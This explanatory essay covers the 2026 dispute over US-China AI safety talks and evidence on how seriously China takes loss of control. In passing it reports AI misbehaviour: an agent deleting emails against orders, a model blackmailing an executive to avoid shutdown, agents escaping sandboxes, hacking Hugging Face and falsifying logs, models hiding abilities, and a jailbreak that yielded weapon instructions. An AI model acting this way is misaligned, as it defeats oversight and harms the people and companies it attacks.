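# How AI Safety Researchers Defend Engagement with China

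## What the critics of AI safety talks with China object to

Several of the scientists who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe want the United States and China to talk to each other about preventing one. Critics in Washington call the idea naive, or worse. The dispute became public over a panel at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, held on the "existential threat" of AI and the need for international cooperation. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, spoke on the panel. Two guests from China joined by video: Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who chairs the country's national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

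In the transcript printed with Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Tegmark, Krueger and Zeng agree that the best-known warnings, such as the physics Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not overstated. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports, slightly inaccurately, that all four panelists agreed. Sanders asked the fourth, Xue, a different question: whether countries had come together effectively against the threat. Xue thought they had not. He later proposed "safe zones" in which China and the United States could work on AI safety while their rivalry continued.

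Critics objected to the panel before it began. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* quotes a post in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and said that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. In a post reported by Fox News, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, complained about reciprocity, writing that a senator was offering China a seat at the table just after Beijing had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup whose founders had already moved to Singapore. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the conservative Hudson Institute, told Fox that he respected Sanders's worries about AI but found them overstated, and that Americans should not work through them in partnership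 with an adversary. According to Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the Chinese involvement "concerning".

Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. He told reporters that competition between the two countries did not rule out working together to keep AI safe, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). This is a fair answer to anyone who thought the invitation itself improper, but it does not address Bessent's question about who would write the rules.

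Some of the hostility came from a group with ties to AI industry money. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, mocked the event as an "anti innovation party" with guests from "CCP-controlled organizations". NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* traces the group's funding to a political fund whose backers include Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense contractor Palantir. These people stand to lose from regulation of any kind, foreign or domestic. Their claims therefore need careful checking, though a financial interest isn't evidence that they are false.

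### What the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American companies lead, but Seth Center, who headed the State Department's delegation to the official AI talks of 2024, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that Chinese companies are only a few months behind. Washington tries to preserve the lead with export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It still licenses some sales, including sales of Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

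The Capitol panel spent most of its time on loss of control, meaning any situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Krueger said this might happen because companies are trying to build agents, systems that pursue a task for long periods without supervision. An agent is safe only if it has the goals its makers intended, and researchers don't know how to ensure that or check it afterwards. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Zeng described two conditions for loss of control, that people hand decisions to the machine and that they then fail to see whether or when they should step in, perhaps because it works too fast for them.

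The panel's examples were small. Krueger described an agent that kept deleting emails despite repeated orders to stop, after a Meta researcher had asked it to clean up an inbox. Tegmark described an experiment in which a model facing shutdown at five o'clock tried to blackmail the executive responsible. By September, *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* could cite more serious incidents, in which agents had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold them, and hacked other companies. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote it at GovAI, an AI governance research organization. His view is useful here because he favors talks but is realistic about them.

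Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, like the meeting of American and Chinese delegations in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 talks include no officials. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) gives the example of a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and a Tsinghua center have run since 2019. Kimmel cites a count of twelve such dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Track 1.5 talks mix outside experts with officials who attend in a private capacity. The Sanders panel doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories, because a sitting senator chaired it and it was livestreamed.

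### Who defends the talks, and what they want from them

Some defenders of engagement, like Tegmark and Krueger, are technical researchers. Others study governance at policy institutes such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and RAND. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) made this second group's case for engagement in the journal *Foreign Affairs* three weeks before the panel. The rest work for campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at every task.

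However, where someone works is a poor guide to what they are defending, because "talking to China" can mean two quite different proposals.

Supporters of limited engagement want the United States and China to exchange information and warnings while they continue to compete. MacCarthy and Schonander say the purpose should not be to negotiate specific outcomes. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) rejects both trust and any package deal, and asks only that each side see enough of the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that talks are in the United States' own interest because Washington would learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure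 AI and makes the case for AI safety to conservative audiences, calls the Chinese Communist Party an adversary and wants the United States to talk "from a position of strength" (Axios, *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, 2026).

Engagement for restraint is much more ambitious. Its supporters want talks to lead to a joint slowdown or ban on the most dangerous AI development. Sanders is one of them. Twelve days after the panel, his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* called on Trump and Xi to let scientists draw up "AI redlines" and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. In September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the US and again demanded a pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Krueger, Tegmark and MIRI also argue for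 stopping the race. Kimmel, who supports limited engagement, calls one plan of this type "wide-eyed". It would have the two countries declare their computing power and agree to pause AI training by 2029.

The difference matters because an objection can defeat one proposal but only slightly weaken the other. Showing that Beijing would cheat on a treaty, for example, badly weakens the case for restraint but hardly affects the case for swapping warnings. Bessent's own record shows how different the proposals are, since he took up something close to limited engagement without joining Sanders. By November 2026 he was promoting an official dialogue with China, including a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents, while warning against illusions about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

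### The six criticisms

The critics rarely set out their case in order, and several were attacking Sanders's wider politics as much as his choice of guests. Their objections can be divided into six claims.

The first objection is that China's concern about AI risk is rhetoric. Center, who was at the 2024 talks, says the American side took its mandate seriously while the Chinese side was courteous, followed its standard diplomatic playbook and chose not to take the risk seriously. Kimmel adds that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", Americans may hear a promise to keep machines under human control, but the same words can mean protecting China's own technology and national security from foreigners. The two governments could therefore sign a statement full of shared terms without agreeing on anything. Center does think that Chinese researchers, and to some extent the leadership,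 have become more serious since 2024.

Critics also object that talks achieve nothing when they are needed. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The same could happen if an AI accident occurred during a political dispute. Kimmel, who gives these examples, rejects the conclusion that cooperation is hopeless, but his own survey gives the pessimists some support. He asked veterans of official US-China dialogues, and people now in Track 2 talks on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups valued cooperation, but the veterans gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use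 of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software.

A third group of critics says that Beijing will not keep its word. Jack Butler made this argument in a *Wall Street Journal* newsletter column, which Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026) reproduces. He replies to defenders who cite Cold War arms control that the Soviets frequently broke their agreements and that only credible American force secured compliance. In 2015 the American and Chinese governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking for the benefit of their companies. Kimmel describes that accord as short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* argues that China could get around an agreement without cheating, by exempting military research, disputing American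 measurements, or deciding that a given model falls just below the negotiated threshold.

None of the panel's critics clearly argues that talks leak know-how, although this may be the most practical objection. To discuss how to test a model for dangerous abilities, experts have to describe tests, failures and safeguards, and describing a safeguard also hints at how to get around it. Much safety research is also dual-use, because a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. Congress already believes that China is taking what it can. *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026), from House Select Committee Democrats, records a hearing held two weeks before the panel on Chinese efforts to acquire frontier AI despite export controls, including through distillation, which means training one model on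 the outputs of another. Stoll likewise ties Tsinghua, Xue's university, to the Chinese military and to cyber-espionage. None of this is about safety talks, so a critic who cites it is inferring that a country that steals technology would also use the talks to acquire it.

Critics also charge that the talks serve to slow the United States. Sanders made this charge easier to bring in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on new AI data centers until Congress passed broader rules. His office said the bill was meant to slow AI development, and even a Democratic colleague, Mark Warner, called the moratorium "idiocy". Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to Trump, argued in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026) that if America slows down, China will catch up and set the terms. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t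 and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, which addresses Sanders's push for a slowdown in general, argues that China would not reciprocate and that, since international rules tend to follow power, a country that gives up its lead also gives up its say over how others use AI. Bessent told an audience in June that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI, as quoted in Sen. Jim Banks's office's *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

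Some critics go further and believe Beijing is involved in the slowdown campaign itself. Lonsdale says China is "desperate to use the left" to set America back, and the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* suggests that China is stoking opposition to data centers. Grogan cites $39 million in foreign donations to groups that oppose the centers but does not say the donors were Chinese.

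Finally, critics claim that the Chinese participants speak for the state and that Beijing uses the talks for its own ends. They point to the official posts that Xue and Zeng hold. Grogan calls the two "AI officials" and says their appearance served to legitimize China's approach to governing AI. Kimmel reports that hawks also think China gives up very little in direct talks and can gain just by prolonging them, because a long negotiation delays binding rules and lets Beijing pose as a responsible power. He thinks Washington may have similar reasons to talk and do nothing.

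## Whether China shares the concern about losing control of AI

Defenders of engagement usually answer the charge that China's concern is empty rhetoric by quoting Chinese scientists and officials who worry about losing control of AI. The quotations support an argument that influential people in China have this fear, that they are sincere, and that their fear affects what China does. If all three claims are true, the two countries have a common interest to discuss.

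Any of these premises can be false while the others are true. For example, a scientist can be sincere but have no influence, and an influential leader can repeat a phrase that an aide wrote for foreign audiences. Both sides in the dispute also tend to fail to distinguish between what Chinese scientists say, what leaders say, what the rules require and what companies do, though the evidence on these does not all support the same conclusion.

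### What Chinese scientists say

Some Chinese scientists sound as alarmed as anyone on the Sanders panel. In 2024 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humans had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The speech appears in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which also profiles two of Sanders's guests, Xue and Zeng. Xue co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control". Zeng signed the 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

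Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adds three people who get less attention abroad. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was mostly hopeful when he wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the security risks of such machines, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says safety and capability should advance at the same rate. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of the field in China, said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about neural networks that nobody can fully explain or make reliable, not about a machine that resists its operators, so his remark is weaker evidence of concern about losing control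 of AI than it sounds.

Nobody knows how many Chinese scientists worry about losing control of AI. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, found experts in both countries who worry about AI systems escaping human control. But they searched for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", kept statements that acknowledged extreme dangers, and did not try to describe the debate over how likely those dangers are. This kind of search can show that senior Chinese scientists hold such fears, but not how common the fears are. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo that defenders of engagement can quote, has the same limitation. MIRI also has a stake in the answer because it campaigns for an international halt.

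### Whether the scientists mean it

Logogram finds it unlikely that Chinese scientists talk about safety to falsely reassure foreigners, because most of the statements it cites are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad.

Less sinister motives are harder to rule out. Logogram thinks some experts, especially those who took up AI safety recently and have little to say about it, probably comment on it to join a global class of farsighted scientists. Zhang is also chief scientist at a company that sells AI security products. Chinese intellectuals speak freely only where the leadership has not yet settled on a view. So now that Xi Jinping has warned publicly about loss of control, an expert who repeats the warning reveals less about his own beliefs than Huang did in 2021.

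How these people use their budgets is better evidence. Zhou's laboratory produces much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Huang has called for spending as much on handling the risks as on development, but his academy has not been a major producer of safety research. When an interviewer asked him whether pushing both capability and safety was contradictory, he answered that one should build stronger shields and not blunt the spear. Huang may well be sincere, but his example shows that a Chinese scientist can sign a call for a pause and later argue for better defenses instead of a slowdown, which is awkward for those who want talks to lead to restraint.

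Few Chinese people work on AI safety full-time, but this is not good evidence of indifference, because hardly anyone will pay them to do it. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent safety work in China has "basically no money". Chinese law requires charities to operate under party leadership, and no Chinese billionaire has financed the field as American donors have. Ambitious graduates who care about the subject are expected to find a "real" job eventually.

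Chinese AI safety research has still grown. The usual figures come from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that promotes AI safety. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. By mid-2026, Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Concordia's 2026 report, cited by The Korea Times, put the rise between June 2025 and April 2026 at roughly 60 percent.

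These numbers are consistent, since growth from 15 papers a month to about 55 over roughly two and a half years is a little under 60 percent every ten months. If Concordia kept its counting rules the same, the recent rise continues an older trend and is not a sudden reaction to the AI accidents of summer 2026. But only some of the papers concern loss of control, because "frontier safety" is a broad category. In the 2024 edition, it included work on misuse in biology and chemistry and on making models forget hazardous knowledge, alongside tests for "power-seeking". A raw count also rises when a whole field is growing, so the figures don't show that safety takes up a larger share of Chinese AI research than it used to.

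### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of the worried scientists now have an official platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It started in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in 2023. CnAISDA's history is the best evidence that concern has spread from scientists towards the state.

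Singer and colleagues reconstruct the history of China's AI safety institute from documents and dozens of interviews. After Tegmark spoke about safety at a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panelists replied that they would like China to have its own institute. A month later the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The leadership didn't say which risks it had in mind, and the official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute. China eventually joined many of them into a network and presented it at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

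This is encouraging for defenders of engagement, since the idea came from abroad and Chinese experts got it through their own political system. But the resulting association, CnAISDA, is modest. Its listed phone number and address are at Tsinghua. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not, and it has no power over companies. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions. Singer and colleagues believe that its leading experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government backs it mostly to gain a place in those discussions. A critic can therefore accept that the experts are sincere and still doubt that the government shares their fear.

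The same study proposed a test: whether senior leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and whether concrete commitments would follow. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference records progress on engagement but little on commitments. CnAISDA hosted the event's first plenary on AI safety, and Premier Li Qiang gave opening remarks. The conference released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how anyone would carry them out.

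### What Chinese leaders say

Xi went further in July 2026, when he attended the Shanghai conference for the first time. MIRI quotes his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", through laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI stays "always under human control". Xiao Qian, deputy director of a Tsinghua center on international security, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that one of the speech's four main parts was about safety.

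Other senior officials had said similar things. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious, serious threat that people are ignoring.

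Some evidence suggests that the scientists influenced this language. In 2021 an advisory body that Xue chaired published ethical norms for AI that asked developers to ensure that AI "is always under human control". Xi used the same phrase, at least in English translation, five years later. This doesn't prove that he got it from Xue, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that much of the academic debate has had little influence on policy. But the 2021 norms make it seem unlikely that the leadership invented its concern for the 2026 summit season.

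MIRI's memo covers the speech selectively, though. Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others", as The Korea Times reports. Both phrases target American export controls and blacklists. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks might become another attempt to contain China's technology. When Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, the state newspaper *China Daily* dismissed the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, an analyst quoted in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, reconciles these statements well. She thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

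The government statements in MIRI's memo call for frameworks, institutions, rules and warning systems, and none offers to slow Chinese AI development. They are good evidence that China will talk, which is what MIRI set out to show, but much weaker evidence that China would accept the halt MIRI wants.

### The argument that China worries about other things

Kyle Chan favors cooperation with China, but in an essay published in *Business Standard* in September 2026, he argues that AI safety experts too often assume China shares their worries. China's leaders and the founders of its AI companies don't warn that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did in 2015. The idea is neither central to Chinese policy nor part of Chinese tech culture.

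Chan attributes the difference to expectations about timing. American companies are focused on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, and many of their leaders think the process could soon escape human control. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and have progressed more slowly, so they believe the takeoff is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, which gives them little reason to accept a slowdown to avoid a crisis they don't expect, especially while their companies are trying to go faster and close the gap.

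According to Chan, the policymakers worry instead about political and social dangers: deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, emotional dependence, harm to children, and unrest that could threaten the party's rule. Most of China's AI regulation deals with dangers like these.

A November 2025 report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that helps write the country's AI standards, supports him on timing. It ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the academy gave loss of control over very advanced AI a "medium-low priority", rating the harm as very severe but unlikely in the near term. It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. This position is coherent and acknowledges the risk, but it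 gives a government no reason to stop anything now.

Official language has changed since then. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI standards, published the third version of its AI safety framework in September 2026. MIRI quotes the framework as saying that AI "has demonstrated a self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement, and that whether humans can still anticipate and control the process "demands attention and vigilance". The framework also discusses reports of models that resist shutdown, hide their abilities during tests and break out of containment. It doesn't say when a crisis might come, but the committee probably wouldn't describe self-improvement as already happening if it thought the prospect was remote.

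Chan himself reports signs of change. Chinese state media widely covered the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A senior official of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main internet regulator, cited American breakouts when he warned of "extreme loss of control". If Chan is right that Beijing is calm because of a forecast, new evidence can change its view, and he describes this starting to happen. His objection is strong against the claim that China already fully shares the American fear, but weaker as a prediction about 2027.

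### What Chinese rules require

In late 2024 leading Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on "AI safety". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as a sign of surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese official language, thinks he misread it. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration released standards listing 31 main safety risks. Some are familiar abroad, but violations of "core socialist values" come first. The standards also require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly.

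Sample test questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity". When the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs, two named none and instead praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the standards, so they knew what "safety" meant to the regulator.

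This is a serious problem for anyone who counts Chinese safety rules as evidence of shared concern, but a single document can both censor political content and express fear of losing control of AI. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 TC260 text that does both. Providers must "pay close attention" to long-term risks and "treat with caution" models that can deceive humans or copy themselves. They must also suspend the service if a user enters illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day. A company can easily tell whether it has followed the suspension rule, but it is unclear what would count as breaking the one about deceptive models.

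The pattern continued in later rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the second version of TC260's framework as a useful guide to official thinking and perhaps to future regulation, but not a binding document. The third version imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities, according to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the AI clause added to China's Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements. But the government has issued a binding regulation on AI companions that, among other things, bans virtual partner services for minors.

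A stronger law is at least under discussion. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the central government to have explicit power to suspend dangerous AI projects. He admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

The fear of losing control of AI has influenced what Chinese officials write but has had little effect on what they enforce. Critics can fairly point this out if they apply the same standard to the United States, which has no comprehensive federal requirement that companies tell the public about serious AI incidents. Few people would conclude from this that Americans are not worried.

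### What Chinese companies do

Company practice is the weakest part of the defenders' case. Concordia found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis found a much lower rate among individual models. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and could match a published safety result to only 31. Only nine had such results at or before launch.

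These findings are compatible. A developer that issued forty models and published one test would count in full towards Concordia's total but would score 2.5 percent by SemiAnalysis's method. SemiAnalysis also included older and smaller models. Both methods count only published tests, and companies may have run others without publishing them. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, although the leading American companies publish safety reports for some major models. Its most relevant finding for loss of control is that no major Chinese developer has released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

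AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, though it also called compliance patchy worldwide.

One recent example of restraint comes from Z.ai, a Beijing developer. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, a model nearly as good at hacking as its American rivals. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and modify it, because of the cybersecurity risk. A delay gives defenders time to fix their software. But Z.ai meant to publish the weights eventually, and acknowledged that it could not then control how people changed the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

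Outsiders might not hear about an AI accident in China. Alex Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. He read Chinese developers' technical papers and found reports of agents that exploited network access and sometimes crashed internal systems. None of the papers disclosed an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or attacked another company. This could mean that no such incident has happened in China, or that none has been made public.

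### What "secure and controllable" commits China to

In July Xi urged countries to "ensure that AI is secure and controllable". Kimmel warns that this phrase can mean either human control of machines or protection of Chinese technology from foreigners. The China Media Project's findings add a third meaning, political control over what a model says.

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model on Chinese chips. The model refuses to discuss Taiwanese democracy, and in testing it sometimes switches off the software that monitors it to finish a task faster. The company now wants to publish the weights.

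If "controllable" means that humans can stop and correct a model, this model is not controllable. China would have to require tests for that behavior and block the model's release until the company had fixed the problem. Publishing the weights would be especially hard to justify, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

If "secure and controllable" AI means AI that doesn't depend on foreigners, a model developed in China easily qualifies. China would be committing to replace American chips and software and to keep out foreign products it distrusts. In a recent case cited by Xiao, Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in it. On this reading, the goal gives China a reason to develop its own models faster.

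The model also passes if the phrase means that the party controls political content. The company would have to maintain its question bank and register the model with the regulator, but it would not have to check whether the model tampers with its monitoring.

Xi's words about keeping AI "always under human control" support the first reading. But in the same speech he endorsed "open-source and openness". If he meant open-source models, he endorsed a practice that makes human control harder. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* cautions, however, that the phrase is a political slogan from 2017 and covers more than the open-source models Western newspapers took it to mean.

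Chinese officials probably don't choose between the meanings. A researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, quoted in China Daily, wrote on the regulator's website that the second framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. One phrase covers all three, so an American negotiator would gain little by getting Beijing to agree to it. It would be more useful to agree on a test, such as whether a model ever disables its monitoring, and on what happens when a model fails.

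### Whether talks need a shared fear

Limited engagement does not require a shared fear of runaway AI. Xiao's list of subjects for the official dialogue starts with misuse by non-state actors, which she considers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, followed by malfunctions of advanced systems. She takes the larger danger seriously, having called in 2025 for the two countries to "address the existential risks of AI", but this program is more modest. Chan also thinks the governments could begin with threats from third parties or from the technology itself. Neither government wants terrorists to design a virus with AI or an autonomous agent to hack its companies by accident. Kimmel's veteran diplomats thought two topics were likely to be productive, and one of them, fixing weaknesses in open-source software, requires no belief in runaway AI.

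Engagement aimed at restraint requires China to share the fear of losing control of AI, or something close to it. A government will accept a slowdown only if it thinks the danger avoided outweighs the progress given up. If Beijing expects the danger to arrive in twenty years, its best policy is to catch up first and negotiate later. Evidence that both countries dislike terrorists doesn't change that calculation, so it doesn't support the case for the treaty Sanders wants.

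There is reasonable evidence that China takes misuse seriously, particularly in cybersecurity. The state think tank that ranked loss of control low also tested 15 Chinese coding models and reported that non-experts could get working attack code from them in 32.7 percent of attempts. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities. Afterward, the head of China's main security agency warned that AI-led attacks now threatened critical infrastructure.

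Practice has lagged behind here too. The China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, from late 2025, described how the project's staff easily got instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax from DeepSeek and Alibaba models, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. Safeguards may have improved somewhat since. According to the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Concordia reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were getting better in the frontier models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. That is roughly what one would expect if developers respond first to dangers they can already see.

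An agreement about third parties would leave out much of what worries each side, because China fears American cyberweapons as well as criminals, and the United States fears Chinese cyberweapons. The two governments also disagree about who the third parties are. The chair's statement at the 2026 Shanghai conference called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists and extremists, and Xiao adds joint responses to disinformation. But under the sample test questions that the China Media Project examined, academic research or a public artwork can count as "terrorism and extremism", and negative foreign opinion of China is a possible security risk. American negotiators would do better to agree to act against specific threats, such as building a pathogen or attacking a power grid, than to promise help against anyone Beijing calls an extremist.

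## Why a channel should exist before a crisis

The most concrete result of limited engagement so far is an agreement to set up an incident channel, which the two governments would use to warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. Defenders of engagement say the countries need this channel well before a crisis.

These researchers argue that an AI system can do damage within minutes, but the victim may need days to find out whose system it was and whether anyone sent it. A government that can't ask has to guess, and if it suspects a rival, it may conclude that it is under attack. To ask, officials have to know whom to call, and both sides have to mean roughly the same thing by words like "incident" and "control". Officials can't settle these things while a power grid is failing, so they have to do it beforehand.

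People in both countries worry about such a misreading. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had warned in May that the victim of a malfunctioning AI system could mistake the malfunction for an attack.

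The evidence is better for some steps of the argument than for others. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the first step. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the company during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to VOA. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A foreign government would probably need longer than the week the developer took.

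The second step, that a government left guessing may assume an attack, is mostly conjecture. No government is known to have mistaken an AI accident for an act of war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios of an AI error starting or widening a war are still lacking, and that somebody should work them out before the consequences are terrible. Governments also tolerate a great deal of hacking without responding with military force. The plausible danger is narrower. A government might assume an attack if it found an unexplained intrusion into an important system when both sides already expected trouble, for instance during a standoff over Taiwan.

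The third step in the argument is that preparation takes time, as the slow pace of the two governments' own talks shows. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* says that governments have often acted on new technologies only after a shock. The Chernobyl disaster, for example, led to international reporting of nuclear accidents. American experts whom its author has met in Track 2 talks want early warning and incident reporting for AI before a similar disaster happens.

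### From Geneva to New York

In 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that advanced AI could do serious harm. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and approved the talks that opened in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi appeared serious about an emergency channel for AI.

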